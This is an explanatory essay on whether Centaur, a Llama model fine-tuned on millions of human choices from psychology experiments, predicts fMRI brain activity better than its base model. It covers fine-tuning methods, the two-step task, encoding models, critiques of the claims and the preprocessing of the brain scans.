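# Do language models fine-tuned on human behaviour come to resemble human brain activity? Tests with fMRI encoding models

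## Language models trained on human choices, and how brain activity is measured

A language model is a neural network trained on very large amounts of text to predict what comes next. In the last few years, some psychologists have trained such models further on records of human behaviour to predict people's choices. These records include which slot machine or lottery a participant picked, and which key they pressed when a letter reappeared. This training might also make the model's internal activity a better match for human brain activity, but that is a separate question and harder to test.

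The main case is Centaur, which Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) describe in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*. They made it by training Llama 3.1 70B, an open language model from Meta, on about ten million human choices. They report that Centaur predicts choices better than Llama does, and that its internal states also predict human brain scans better than Llama's, although the training involved no brain data. The second claim is surprising because a choice between two buttons carries at most one bit of information, and it is not obvious why training on millions of such choices should make a network's internal states more like those of a brain.

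According to *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026), a critical paper, projects that train language models on human choices treat the replication of behaviour as a sign of some underlying cognitive alignment between model and human. Brain scans offer evidence about this alignment beyond behaviour itself.

### Inside the language model

Llama is a transformer, the standard design for language models. It cuts a text into tokens (words or fragments of words) and turns each token into a vector, which in Llama 3.1 70B is a list of 8,192 numbers. The vector then passes through 80 layers. Each layer has two parts: self-attention, which brings in information from earlier positions in the text, and a feedforward network, which works on each position by itself. Neither part overwrites the vector. Each one computes an update and adds it on. Leaving out some rescaling, a layer does this:

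x ← x + attention(x, earlier positions)

x ← x + feedforward(x)

The running sum x is called the residual stream. Its value at one layer and one position in the text is an internal state of the model, and researchers compare these states with brain scans. After the last layer, the model converts the vector x into a probability for every possible next token.

The model's attention covers only the text so far. If the text records somebody playing a game, the model's internal state just before a choice therefore depends on everything the player has seen and done up to that point, and on nothing that came later. This makes the internal state a reasonable stand-in for the player's situation at that moment.

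Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on new, usually more specialised text. In behavioural fine-tuning, the text records psychology experiments, and the model is trained to predict what the participants did. The base model is the model before fine-tuning.

Centaur had a forerunner with nearly the same name, described in *Turning Large Language Models into Cognitive Models* (Binz and Schulz, 2024). It used logistic regression to predict human choices from the final layer of an older 65-billion-parameter LLaMA. On a set of about 13,000 gambling problems, it predicted choices better than a specialised psychological model. But fitting the regression did not change LLaMA's internal states, so the forerunner could not be used to test whether training on human choices makes those states more like brain activity.

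### How Binz and colleagues built Centaur

The training data is Psych-101, a collection of 160 experiments with 60,092 participants and 10,681,650 choices, all written out in English. Binz and colleagues transcribed the experiments by hand. Each text contains the instructions followed by one participant's complete session, trial by trial, up to about 32,768 tokens. In one experiment, the participant chooses repeatedly among four options whose payoffs drift. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2024) print part of such a session in *Centaur*, the preprint of the same work. Its many lines are nearly identical, and each gives the key the person pressed, the points they got, and double angle brackets marking the human response.

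The collection includes only experiments that have public data for every trial and can be put into text without losing much information. This favours learning and decision-making tasks and leaves out most research on perception. Binz and colleagues acknowledge that the participants also come mainly from rich Western countries.

Retraining all 70 billion parameters would have been expensive. Binz and colleagues instead stored Llama's weights at a coarse precision of four bits each, froze them, and added small trainable pieces called low-rank adapters alongside every linear operation in the attention and feedforward parts. If X is the input to such an operation and W its frozen weight matrix, the output becomes

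Y = XW + αXL₁L₂

where W has h rows and o columns, L₁ is h by r, L₂ is r by o, and α sets how strongly the adapter counts. The rank r is 8. So the adapter squeezes its input down to eight numbers and expands those eight numbers back to full width. For a square matrix of 8,192 by 8,192 this means about 131,000 trainable numbers next to 67 million frozen ones. Over the whole model the adapters amount to 0.15% of the base model's parameters.

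Adapters can have a large effect even though they have few parameters. Each one changes what its layer adds to the residual stream, and later layers work on the changed stream, so the changes can build up.

Researchers can also detach the adapters to recover the base model, which allows a clean comparison using the same text, layers and frozen weights. They still run Centaur as an adapter on a base model. *Sparks of In Silico Cognitive Science* (2026) used the released adapter on a four-bit Llama to produce 25 synthetic participants for each experiment it simulated. Binz and colleagues used the same recipe to make Minitaur from the 8-billion-parameter Llama, for people without a large graphics processor, though it performs less well on unfamiliar experiments.

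Training took a single pass over Psych-101, which lasted about five days on one processor. More passes led to overfitting. Binz and colleagues calculated the loss, the quantity that training tries to reduce, only from the model's errors at the human responses. Psych-101 has about 254 million tokens, or roughly 24 for every choice, so most of the text served only as context. Centaur was therefore trained to predict only behaviour, and not the instructions, the points or the next picture on the screen.

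### How much better it predicts choices

For the main test, Binz and colleagues trained on 90% of the participants in each experiment and kept back the other 10%. The score is the average negative log-likelihood, which is the mean of −ln p over all choices, where p is the probability the model gave to the person's actual choice. Lower scores are better. A model that gave every actual choice a probability of 1 would score 0, and one that gave each of two options a probability of 0.5 would score 0.69.

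Centaur scored 0.44 and Llama 0.58, which means that Centaur typically assigned a probability of about 64% to the person's actual choice and Llama about 56%. These are geometric averages over very different experiments, some with more than two options, so they are not the share of choices guessed correctly. The gain per choice is modest, with a Cohen's d of 0.20, which is conventionally small. The p-value is tiny mostly because the test set contains nearly a million responses. But the gain multiplies across choices, so over 100 choices an average advantage of 0.14 makes the observed sequence about a million times more probable under Centaur than under Llama.

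Binz and colleagues also compared Centaur with cognitive models, the small hand-built models of mental processes that psychologists normally use. Centaur did better in all but one experiment. They then tried experiments that were not in Psych-101:

| Test (average negative log-likelihood) | Centaur | Llama | Cognitive model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New participants, familiar experiments | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
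| Two-step task with a new cover story | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Bandit game with three options | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Logical reasoning | 1.65 | 1.92 | none fitted |

The second row matters most for the question about brain activity, because some of the people scanned played the game with that cover story. But fine-tuning showed no clear benefit on one of six further tests, a long sequential decision task, where the difference between Centaur and Llama was too small to distinguish from chance (p = 0.144).

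For all these scores, the model is given the participant's real earlier choices before it predicts the next one, which helps because people are consistent in their habits. In two experiments, Binz and colleagues also had Centaur predict each response without that history, and it did only about as well as the cognitive models. At least in those two cases, much of its advantage came from patterns in a person's previous answers.

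A harder test is to let the model play by itself, with its own choices fed back in as input. Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025) write in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, a critique of Centaur, that a real simulator of participants would have to produce human-like behaviour across cognitive tasks. Binz and colleagues ran such simulations in three tasks. In one of these, a two-option bandit game, Centaur averaged 54.1 points, compared with 52.8 for people. This is encouraging, but the simulations covered only three of a very large number of tasks.

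### What an fMRI scanner measures

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracks the oxygen in blood. Haemoglobin that has given up its oxygen slightly disturbs the scanner's magnetic field, and the scanner detects this in each voxel, a small cube of brain tissue. Active neurons use oxygen, but the blood supply usually overcompensates, so the tissue then has more oxygenated blood than before and the signal rises. Epp, Castrillón and colleagues (2025), in *BOLD signal changes can oppose oxygen metabolism across the human cortex*, measured all of these steps in 40 people doing mental arithmetic. In the areas that responded positively, blood flow rose by 6.5%, oxygen use by 3.1% and the ordinary fMRI signal by 0.37%.

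So the effect is tiny, and it is mixed with noise from head movements, breathing, the pulse and scanner drift. Because no model can predict the random part of the measurement, even a perfect model of the brain would correlate with the scans at well below 1. The highest score any model could reach given this noise is called the noise ceiling.

The signal is also slow. It peaks about 6 seconds after a brief burst of neural activity, dips below its starting level between 10 and 15 seconds, and returns to normal by about 20, according to *Functional Neuroimaging in Traumatic Brain Injury*. The scanner takes a picture of the whole brain every two or three seconds. If a player makes a choice, sees the result and chooses again within a few seconds, the blood responses overlap. Some experimenters space events out to avoid this. *BOLD5000, a public fMRI dataset while viewing 5000 visual images* showed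 each picture for one second and then waited nine. Decision games usually move faster, so the analyst has to separate the responses afterwards.

Epp and colleagues found that in about 40% of the voxels with a significant response, oxygen use moved in the opposite direction to the fMRI signal. This need not lower an encoding model's score, because a regression can assign negative weights as easily as positive ones. But a model said to predict brain activity is predicting blood oxygenation, and a rise in a region's signal does not guarantee that its neurons were more active.

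### Encoding and decoding

An encoding model is a regression that predicts measured brain activity from a description of what the person saw or did. Here the description is the language model's internal state. In its simplest form, for one region of the brain,

yₜ ≈ w · xₜ + b

where xₜ is the internal state at event t, yₜ is the region's response to that event, and the analyst estimates the weights w and the constant b from part of the data. The prediction score is the correlation between predicted and measured responses in the remaining data. Researchers do this once with Centaur's internal states and once with Llama's, and compare.

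A decoder does the reverse of an encoding model. It uses the brain scan to predict something about the task, such as which button the person was about to press.

In their methods section, Binz and colleagues describe an encoding analysis, in which they predict fMRI data from the models' internal states. But in the legend of their main brain figure, they write that the correlations show how well neural activity "can be decoded" from those states. This is a slip of wording, but a reader who takes it literally will expect the wrong kind of evidence. A decoder can succeed because one small area contains enough information, even if activity in the rest of the brain remains unexplained. An encoding score reflects how much of a particular region's activity the internal states account for.

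A high encoding score shows that a model's internal state contains something that varies with the brain signal, but the state as a whole may look nothing like brain activity. If most of the 8,192 numbers in the state have no counterpart in the brain, the regression can give them weights near zero and still predict the signal well from the rest.

### The two-step task

The brain data for the main Centaur test come from people playing the two-step task. Daw, Gershman and colleagues (2011) designed the task, in *Model-based influences on humans' choices and striatal prediction errors*, to separate two ways of learning from reward. In the spaceship version included in Psych-101, the player first picks one of two spaceships. The ship then flies to one of two planets. Each planet has two aliens, and the player asks one of them for treasure, which the alien may or may not give.

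Each ship flies to its usual planet on 70% of flights (a common transition) and to the other planet on 30% (a rare transition). These odds never change, but each alien's chance of paying out does. In the usual arrangement, which Kool, Cushman and Gershman (2016) describe in *When Does Model-Based Control Pay Off?*, that chance drifts at random between 25% and 75%, so the player has to keep learning.

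Suppose ship V usually flies to planet S, and ship F usually flies to planet M. The player picks V but lands on M, asks alien G for treasure, and gets it. Which ship should the player pick next?

A habit-like learner repeats choices that were rewarded. It chose V and got treasure, so it becomes more likely to choose V again, regardless of the flight's unusual route. Reinforcement-learning researchers call this model-free learning. A planner uses its knowledge of the routes. Suppose the treasure raises its estimate of alien G's value by some amount d. G lives on planet M, where F goes 70% of the time and V only 30%, so if G is the alien the planner would ask there, its estimate of F rises by 0.7d and its estimate of V by 0.3d. This shifts the planner towards F, the ship it did not take. This is called model-based learning, where "model" means the player's knowledge of how the game works.

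| What happened after choosing V | Habit-like learner | Planner |
|---|---|---|
| Common transition, treasure | more likely to repeat V | more likely to repeat V |
| Common transition, nothing | less likely | less likely |
| Rare transition, treasure | more likely | less likely |
| Rare transition, nothing | less likely | more likely |

Only the rare transitions distinguish the two. The player's winnings are little help, because planning does not earn more in this version of the game, as Kool and colleagues showed in simulations.

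People use both habit and planning. Daw and colleagues scanned 17 people over about 200 trials each. For the median player, habit-like values got 61% of the weight and planned values 39%, but the split varied a good deal between individuals. When Centaur plays the game by itself, its runs also range from pure habit to pure planning, with mixtures in between.

Daw and colleagues found the same mixture in the brain scans. Activity in the ventral striatum, a structure deep in the brain, reflected planning as well as habit-like learning, although many researchers had expected it to reflect only the latter. On the right side, it reflected planning more strongly in players whose choices showed more planning. fMRI can therefore detect at least some of what drives people's choices in this game, which makes the game a sensible place to look for an effect of behavioural fine-tuning.

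## Why predicting choices better could make a model more brain-like, and why it might not

Binz and colleagues did not train Centaur on brain data, so if its internal states match brain activity better than Llama's, the improvement must come from the training on choices. This training might improve the match because people's choices depend on hidden quantities, such as how much reward they expect from each option and how much the last result surprised them. The brain carries signals that vary with these quantities, and a model that predicts choices well has to compute them too, or something equivalent. A linear regression on the model's internal states can then use them to predict the scan.

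### From choices to hidden quantities

Take the spaceship game. Suppose a habit-like player keeps an estimate Q, for each ship, of the chance that choosing it ends in treasure. After each round the player compares the result r (1 for treasure, 0 for nothing) with the estimate for the chosen ship, and corrects the estimate:

δ = r − Q

Q ← Q + αδ

Here δ is the reward prediction error, or surprise, and α is a learning rate between 0 and 1. If Q was 0.5 and α is 0.4, treasure produces a surprise of 0.5 and raises the estimate to 0.7. The player then picks ship V over ship F with probability

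P(V) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(Q_V − Q_F)))

where β sets how strictly the player follows the estimates. With estimates of 0.7 and 0.5 and β = 5, the player picks V 73% of the time.

Researchers can't observe Q or δ directly, but they can fit α and β to a person's choices, compute Q and δ for every round, and look for brain activity that follows them. Daw and colleagues did this and found a signal in the ventral striatum that followed δ.

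A language model that predicts this player's choices gets at Q indirectly. Rearranging the formula gives

ln(P(V) / P(F)) = β(Q_V − Q_F)

so a model that assigns the right probabilities has in effect worked out the difference between the two values. The difference is also in a convenient form. Leaving out some rescaling, a transformer gets its token probabilities by multiplying the final vector by a matrix and normalising the result. The log odds of two keys are therefore a weighted sum of the numbers in that vector, and a weighted sum is exactly what the encoding regression looks for. If Centaur's probabilities are closer to the player's than Llama's are, its final state holds a better estimate of the value difference. It should then do better at predicting any brain region that follows that difference.

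### Earlier results in vision and language

The idea that a network can become brain-like without training on brain data predates Centaur by about a decade. Yamins, Hong and colleagues tested it on vision in *Performance-optimized hierarchical models predict neural responses in higher visual cortex* (2014). They recorded from 168 sites in the inferior temporal cortex, a late stage of the brain's object-recognition pathway, while two macaques viewed images of faces, chairs, planes and other objects on cluttered backgrounds. They ran the same 5,760 images through thousands of artificial neural networks. For each network, they measured how well a simple classifier could name the object's category from the network's output, and how well a linear regression on that output could predict the neurons' responses to new images.

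Networks that recognised objects better also predicted the neurons' responses better. The correlation was 0.55 among 2,016 networks with randomly drawn settings, and 0.78 among 2,043 networks from a search for good object recognition. Differences in object recognition therefore accounted for 30% and 61% of the variation in how well the networks predicted the neurons. The best object recognisers did as well at this as networks from a separate search for good neural prediction, even though the search that found them used no neural data.

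Yamins and colleagues then built a larger network for object recognition, which predicted 48.5% of the variance in the neurons' responses that was not noise, nearly twice as much as the best comparison model. To test whether category information alone could do as well, they also predicted the responses from the correct category labels. The labels beat chance but did significantly worse than the network, so the network's success did not come only from category information.

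*The neural architecture of language* (Schrimpf, Blank and colleagues, 2021) tested how well 43 language models predicted three sets of brain recordings from people reading or listening. Two sets were fMRI and one came from electrodes placed on the brain. Models that were better at predicting the next word also predicted the recordings better, with an average correlation of 0.44 across the three sets, or about 19% of the variation between models. Performance on the other language tasks tested did not have this relationship with the brain data. Models that better predicted how long people took to read each word also predicted the recordings better. This is the closest precedent for Centaur because it links a model's fit to behaviour with its fit to the brain.

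The strongest model, GPT2-xl, came close to 100% of the noise ceiling on two of the sets and reached 32% on the third. The ceilings for those two sets were correlations of 0.32 and 0.17, so a model could score nearly 100% without predicting most of the measured signal.

Later work has made these results harder to interpret. *Diverse Deep Neural Networks All Predict Human Inferior Temporal Cortex Well, After Training and Fitting* (Storrs et al., 2021) reports the finding in its title. If very different networks all predict brain activity well, a high score does little to show which of them works like the brain. Schrimpf and colleagues themselves found that language models with random weights scored well above chance. But training does seem to add something beyond the network's design. *Diverse task-driven modeling of macaque V4 reveals functional specialization towards semantic tasks* (2024)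 compared networks trained on many different visual tasks. In most of them, the layer that best predicted the later of two visual areas came after the layer that best predicted the earlier one, as one would expect if the network processed images in a similar order to the brain. In the untrained network, the same layer best predicted both areas.

A further difficulty for language is that the models have become too good at predicting words. Oh and Linzen (2026) describe large language models as superhuman at this, and attribute it to more training data and better memory than people have. If a model already predicts words better than human readers do, improving its predictions further may make it less like them. So we cannot assume the 2021 trend holds for a model the size of Llama. This arguably favours behavioural fine-tuning, since Centaur's training rewards it for predicting what people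 do, including their mistakes.

Yamins and colleagues compared thousands of networks and Schrimpf and colleagues compared 43, so they could look for a trend, but the main Centaur comparison has only two models. It can show that this fine-tuning raised the score, but the fine-tuning changed many things about the model, and better prediction of choices is only one possible cause.

### The same choices from different computations

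The weakest step in the argument is the claim that a model must compute the same quantities as the brain to predict choices well. Predicting a choice between two options requires only the difference between their estimated values. A player who estimates the values at 0.7 and 0.5 chooses just like one who estimates them at 0.3 and 0.1, but a brain region that tracks expected reward would respond differently in the two cases.

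Nor does a model need to compute surprise. Writing out the update rule over n choices of the same ship gives

Qₙ = (1−α)ⁿQ₀ + α[rₙ + (1−α)rₙ₋₁ + (1−α)²rₙ₋₂ + … + (1−α)ⁿ⁻¹r₁]

This is a weighted sum of past rewards in which older rewards count for less. A person who learns round by round might compute a prediction error, δ, each time. A transformer receives the whole transcript and can use attention to add up the weighted rewards directly, without computing a prediction error. With α = 0.4, a starting estimate of 0.5 and results of treasure, nothing, treasure, both methods give 0.652, so they produce the same choices.

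An encoding analysis may not show whether a model computes surprise, δ. Because δ = r − Q, a regression can construct it from any internal state that contains both the reward r and the previous estimate Q, by giving r a positive weight and Q a negative one. The model would then predict a surprise signal in the striatum very well without having computed surprise.

*Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* calls the general version of this objection the "ascription fallacy". The fallacy is to conclude that a machine that performs like a person must do so by the same mechanism. It is especially tempting with Centaur because Binz and colleagues trained the model to match human responses, so one would expect a good match whatever the mechanism. The paper extends the objection to brain data, arguing that people and models deal with the same tasks, descriptions and response options, which could make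 their internal activity correlate even if they process the tasks differently. Its own fMRI analysis found high scores for models without task-specific fine-tuning.

There is direct evidence that Centaur's mechanisms differ from ours. In *Centaur: A model without a theory*, Bowers, Puebla and colleagues (2025) argue that basic constraints on human cognition do not limit the model, and that it behaves implausibly under simple manipulations. Kritik Bakis' *Researchers claim their AI model simulates the human mind* reports that they found Centaur could recall up to 256 digits, while people usually manage about seven, and that they could prompt it to give reaction times of one millisecond.

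These results are a serious problem for treating Centaur as a theory of the mind, but less of one for the claim about prediction scores, because the regression can give no weight to whatever lets Centaur remember 249 extra digits. Bowers and colleagues also object that successful prediction is not successful explanation, which applies to brain scans as much as to choices. Even if Centaur predicts a region's activity perfectly, researchers still have to work out which part of Centaur's internal state is responsible for the prediction.

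### Following the same task

Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2025), in *Not Even Wrong*, think the brain result mostly reflects the task. During the spaceship game, a player's brain registers which ships are on offer, where the ship landed and whether there was treasure. The language model reads about the same events, so activity in both varies with them and a regression can link the two. Using David Marr's levels of analysis, a standard scheme in cognitive science, Orr and colleagues argue that the result concerns the problem the brain and model are both solving, and gives no insight into the steps either one takes or the machinery that carries them out. They also stress that the link is indirect, since Binz and colleagues fitted a new regression for every participant and every region.

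*Transforming AI models into useful model organisms* (Toneva, 2026) describes language models that predicted activity in the auditory cortex, even though they had learned only from written text. Longer written words usually have more sounds, so the models' information about letters served as a proxy for the sounds the auditory cortex was responding to. When Toneva's group disrupted the models' information about word length, the models could no longer predict activity in the auditory cortex. She points out that the group caught the problem only because neuroscientists already understand the auditory cortex fairly well. They understand the areas involved in planning and choice less well.

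An encoding model can predict brain activity even when its inputs don't come from a system that can perform the task. *Predicting brain activation maps for arbitrary tasks with cognitive encoding models* uses lists of the mental functions that each task is known to involve, taken from a database called the Cognitive Atlas.

However, this objection doesn't by itself explain why Centaur predicts brain activity better than Llama. Both models read the same transcript, so both have access to every event in the game. This shared task information can easily explain why either model predicts brain activity at all, but it can explain Centaur's advantage only if fine-tuning made the information more prominent in the internal states or easier for a regression to extract. That is quite possible, because rewards and transitions matter for predicting the next choice, while much of what Llama represents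 about an ordinary English text does not. Orr and colleagues seem to have something like this in mind when they write that the fine-tuned model's states contain "marginally more useful information", but this claim about the effects of fine-tuning needs its own test.

### What Centaur learned from people's choices

Knowing how Centaur predicts choices so well would help us judge whether better prediction should make it more brain-like. The argument is stronger if Centaur estimates values than if it relies mostly on people's tendency to repeat earlier choices.

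A model can predict choices better than chance just by learning how often people repeat them. If someone playing a two-key game presses the same key as last time on 80% of rounds, a model that knows only this, and nothing about the rewards, gets an average negative log-likelihood of 0.50, compared with 0.69 for guessing. In *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, Xie and Zhu report that much of Centaur's advantage comes from such sequential dependencies. They tested Centaur with either the task information or the choice history removed. It still beat the specialised cognitive models on some tasks without the task information, but did worse than they did on others without the choice history.

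Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, pushed this further on the four tasks where Centaur fits human behaviour best. One is a game about learning which trees to plant in two gardens, and the others involve bandits, judgements from several cues, and reinforcement learning across several tasks. They changed the text in three ways:

- They deleted the instructions but kept the record of each round, including what the person saw, chose and earned.
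- They replaced the instructions with an order to output the letter J every time, whatever the rest of the text contained.
- They deleted everything except the choices, leaving only a string of key presses.

When the instructions were missing or misleading, Centaur still beat the cognitive models on all four tasks and Llama on two. When given only the key presses, it beat the cognitive models on two tasks. Liu and Ding conclude that Centaur does not really understand the instructions and relies on superficial statistical cues.

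The key-press result is the most damaging, because a model cannot estimate the value of an option from a text that contains no rewards. The other two tests are less convincing. In one, the record still lists a tree's leafiness, the person's decision and the points they got, so a model could work out most of the task without the instructions. In the other, the order to press J conflicts with a transcript in which the person does not always press J. Binz and colleagues trained Centaur to predict what people did, so ignoring the order is the right response.

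The comparison with cognitive models also favours Centaur. For the main test, Binz and colleagues fitted each cognitive model with one set of parameters for all participants, while Centaur could adjust to each person as the session went on. Some of Centaur's lead, including its lead in the key-press condition, may come from adjusting to a participant's tendency to repeat or alternate choices, which a cognitive model with individual parameters might also capture.

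Centaur's predictions do depend on the task. On every task, it did significantly better with the original text than in any of Liu and Ding's altered conditions. People also do repeat their choices, so a model that predicts repetition has learned something true about behaviour, though not necessarily the part that depends on reward.

Live Science asked Centaur's developers about Liu and Ding's findings for *Can AI really simulate human thinking?* (2026), but they had not responded when it was published. Chris Burr of the Alan Turing Institute, who worked on neither study, told Live Science that the wider research programme "is not refuted" but that the critics had done enough to shift the burden of proof, which seems about right.

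Binz and colleagues recall an old worry that researchers would meet any unified model of cognition with an "attack of the killer bees", and they answer it with Centaur's record in prediction contests. This will not satisfy critics who doubt that prediction is the right test. But some of their results bear on whether Centaur takes a shortcut by only picking up general regularities in sequences. In one experiment, Centaur predicted people's responses with 64% accuracy, but its accuracy was only 35% for an artificial agent with matched statistics. The people in the original study showed the same pattern. If Centaur were relying only on the shortcut, we would expect a smaller gap.

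The other result concerns response times, which are usually longer when people are less sure what to do. Binz and colleagues measured the uncertainty in each model's predictions as entropy, −Σ p ln p, and used it to predict nearly four million human response times. The regression with Centaur's entropies explained 87% of the variance, compared with 75% for Llama's. These figures include random effects, which typically absorb stable differences between people or experiments, so entropy alone explains less. Still, the difference suggests that Centaur's predictions contain some information about how hard a decision was, as well as which option the person chose.

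### Three explanations for a higher prediction score

Orr and colleagues ask what anyone would have learned if Centaur's predictions had been no better than chance. The question has a reasonable answer for the brain data, provided that researchers decide in advance what pattern of results each explanation implies. If Centaur predicts brain activity better than Llama, it may share more of the brain's computations, represent the events of the task more clearly, or simply be better at predicting which button the person is about to press.

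| Explanation | Where the gain should appear | When it should appear | What should remove it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared computation | regions that follow value and surprise, such as the ventral striatum | before a choice for value, at feedback for surprise | adding values and prediction errors from a good cognitive model |
| Shared task information | visual areas and other regions that respond to events in the game | at any event that differs from round to round | adding simple labels for the pictures, the transition and the reward |
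| Better tracking of the choice | areas that prepare and control hand movements | before and during the choice | adding the person's actual choice |

Feedback is the most useful moment for separating the first two. Treasure looks the same on the screen whichever alien gives it, but if the player's estimates are accurate, the surprise is 0.75 when the alien gives treasure 25% of the time and 0.25 when it gives treasure 75% of the time. A model with clearer information about the event would better predict the brain's average response to treasure, but it would need a good estimate of the player's expectations to better predict how that response varies from one treasure to the next.

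Feedback also helps to isolate the effect of predicting choices. Before the player acts, Centaur predicts the coming button press better than Llama does. By the time the treasure appears, the button press is already in both models' input. A large gain at feedback would therefore be hard to attribute to better prediction of the choice just made, though it could still reflect better prediction of the next one.

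In practice the patterns will be harder to separate. Because the blood responses to successive events overlap, some of the motor activity from a button press could end up in the feedback estimate. Slow, difficult decisions can keep many regions active for longer, so a model that represents difficulty well might predict activity better almost everywhere. The explanations can also all be true at once, in different regions. Binz and colleagues report a whole-brain average as their main result, which isn't enough to distinguish the explanations, because a small gain everywhere and a large gain confined to motor cortex could produce the same average.

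## Preparing the brain scans: from raw signal to one number per event and region

To tell these explanations apart, an analyst needs to know how strongly each brain region responded at each moment of the game. The scanner measures this only indirectly, through a slow blood response, so each brain image mixes the responses to several recent events. Much of the processing is meant to separate these responses.

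Binz and colleagues used existing brain scans, which Feher da Silva, Lombardi and colleagues had collected for *Rethinking model-based and model-free influences on mental effort and striatal prediction errors* (2023). That study revisited Daw and colleagues' question about habit, planning and surprise signals in the striatum, and also looked at mental effort. Its 94 participants each played about 150 rounds of the two-step task in the scanner, with two choices per round, over three blocks. Some got the magic-carpet cover story and the others an abstract one. Psych-101 contains neither version, and the data predate Centaur, so nobody could have designed the experiment to favour it.

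Binz and colleagues do not give the scanner settings, such as the voxel size or the exact time between pictures, so anyone repeating the analysis needs to get them from the original study.

### Lining up the brains

People move their heads in the scanner, and after even a small movement a given voxel contains slightly different tissue. Binz and colleagues corrected for this with fMRIPrep, a standard preprocessing program. It estimates how the head moved between pictures and realigns them. It then matches the pictures to a detailed anatomical scan of the same person and warps them to fit a template, an average brain used as a common map. After this, a given coordinate refers to roughly the same place in all 94 people. They kept the program's default settings, which left them fewer choices that could have biased the result.

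The warping matches the shapes of brains, but two people with similar folds can still have the same function in slightly different places. Binz and colleagues smoothed the images with a 6 mm Gaussian kernel, which replaces each voxel's value with a weighted average of the values in and around it. The weight falls to half its maximum 3 mm from the centre. Smoothing reduces noise and helps a little with these misalignments, but it also mixes in signal from neighbouring tissue, which is worst in small structures like the ventral striatum.

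### A separate model for each event

The next step turns the time course of each voxel into one number per event. The tool is a general linear model, a regression that explains the signal as a sum of expected time courses. For event i, say the feedback in round ten, it looks like this:

y(t) = βᵢhᵢ(t) + b₁F(t) + b₂S(t) + b₃R(t) + Σₖ cₖmₖ(t) + d(t) + ε(t)

Here y(t) is the signal at time t, and hᵢ(t) is the blood response expected if event i happened alone. F, S and R are the summed expected responses to all the first steps, second steps and feedbacks, excluding event i. The mₖ are measures of head movement, d(t) is a constant plus slow drift, and ε(t) is whatever remains. The regression finds the weights that best fit the signal. The analyst keeps only βᵢ, the beta estimate for event i.

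The analyst then repeats this for each remaining event. Three events in each of 150 rounds require 450 models per player and about 42,300 for the whole group.

One big model could give every event its own weight, but the estimates would be imprecise because responses to nearby events overlap. Under the standard response curve from the SPM software, which Binz and colleagues used, the expected responses to two events 2 seconds apart have a correlation of about 0.8. Estimating both in the same regression makes their standard errors about two thirds larger than for isolated events. The standard errors are larger still in a game where an event has others on both sides.

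Fitting one event at a time avoids most of this noise, because neighbouring events enter the model only through their group averages. But when an event's response differs from its group average, part of the difference ends up in the estimates for nearby events. Suppose the second step in round ten produced an unusually large response. The model subtracts only the average second-step response, so if the first step came 2 seconds earlier, about 80% of the excess ends up in the first step's estimate. The share is about 40% with a gap of 4 seconds, and small and slightly negative with a gap of 10 seconds.

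The severity of this problem depends on the pace of the game. In a version of the task played outside the scanner, described in *Spontaneous mind wandering impairs model-based decision making*, the player's chosen picture stays up for 1.5 seconds before the second step begins. At that pace, the signals from the two steps would be practically impossible to separate, though experimenters can leave longer gaps in the scanner. Even with long gaps, each estimate comes from a single occurrence of a tiny signal, so much of it is noise.

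The response curve is also the same for everyone. If blood flow in some region peaks a second or two later than the curve does, the model will underestimate the response there and misattribute part of it to later events.

### Movement and drift

Realigning the pictures does not remove every effect of head movement on the signal, so the model also includes movement regressors. Binz and colleagues used seven: three for shifts, three for rotations, and one for framewise displacement, which measures the total head movement since the previous picture. These regressors absorb signal changes that coincide with head movement, but they can also absorb real brain activity if people tend to move at particular moments, such as when they press a button or lose a treasure they were counting on.

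The drift term comes from a high-pass filter at 0.01 Hz, which removes fluctuations slower than one cycle per 100 seconds. Scanners drift at about this pace for reasons unrelated to the brain, but some quantities of interest also change slowly. In the two-step task, for example, the chances of reward change gradually over many rounds, so the filter could remove part of a brain signal that tracks a player's overall expectation of reward. Drift faster than the cutoff gets through and can make unrelated signals look related, so it needs a separate control.

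### From voxels to regions

Binz and colleagues then averaged the estimates within regions. For the cortex they used the 100-region version of the Schaefer atlas, in which each region holds very roughly a teaspoon of tissue. The atlas does not cover subcortical regions, and they do not say which map they used for those. They report averaging their scores over 11,374 measurements, which is 94 × 121, so there were apparently 21 regions beyond the 100. It would be useful to know what these were, because the ventral striatum, where one would most want to look for surprise, lies outside the cortex.

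Averaging reduces noise that differs from voxel to voxel. It also keeps the work manageable, with 121 regressions per person instead of tens of thousands. But it loses any pattern finer than a region. If half the voxels in a region respond more strongly when the player picks the first of two carpets, and the other half when the player picks the second, the region carries information about the choice but its average is the same either way. A language model whose internal state distinguished the two carpets would not score any higher for it.

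Binz and colleagues also z-scored the estimates. This normally means subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation, so that regions and people with strong signals do not dominate. However, their phrase "z-scored beta estimates" might instead refer to z-values, which express each estimate relative to its own uncertainty and which nilearn, the software they used for the models, can also report. The two are not equivalent, because z-values are smaller for noisy events.

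The result depends heavily on whether one compares events within a region or regions within an event. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* compared regions within an event, using scans from the same study. It selected the 14 most consistently active regions, gave several general-purpose language models an example of the 14 beta estimates, and had them generate 14 numbers for every decision. On average, these correlated with the human values at between 0.86 and 0.93. However, some regions respond strongly to almost everything in the game and others hardly at all, so a model that copied the example every time would do well. The paper concedes that part of the agreement may come from this stable profile. Binz and colleagues compared events within one region at a time, where a stable profile doesn't help because a constant cannot predict which events produce larger responses.

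### The sentence-reading data

Binz and colleagues used the second dataset mainly to check that fine-tuning had not worsened the model's match with the brain on material unrelated to choices. It comes from Tuckute, Sathe and colleagues (2024), in *Driving and suppressing the human language network using large language models*, who were looking for sentences that would raise or lower activity in the brain's language areas. Five people each read 1,000 varied six-word sentences once, in 20 runs over two sessions. As in the two-step analysis, Tuckute and colleagues made a separate estimate for every event, but they used a different method, adapted to a design without repeats.

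They differ more in how they chose the voxels. The language network is a set of areas, mostly in the left frontal and temporal lobes, that respond much more to language than to other things. Its position varies between people, so each participant did an extra task, called a localiser, to find it. *Joint cortical registration of geometry and function using semi-supervised learning* describes a typical one. People read strings of 12 items, with each item shown on its own for 450 milliseconds, and press a button when a picture of a finger appears at the end. In some blocks the items form sentences, and in others they are nonwords. Both kinds of block involve looking at letters and pressing a button, so voxels that respond more to the sentences are probably responding to language. Two six-minute runs are enough.

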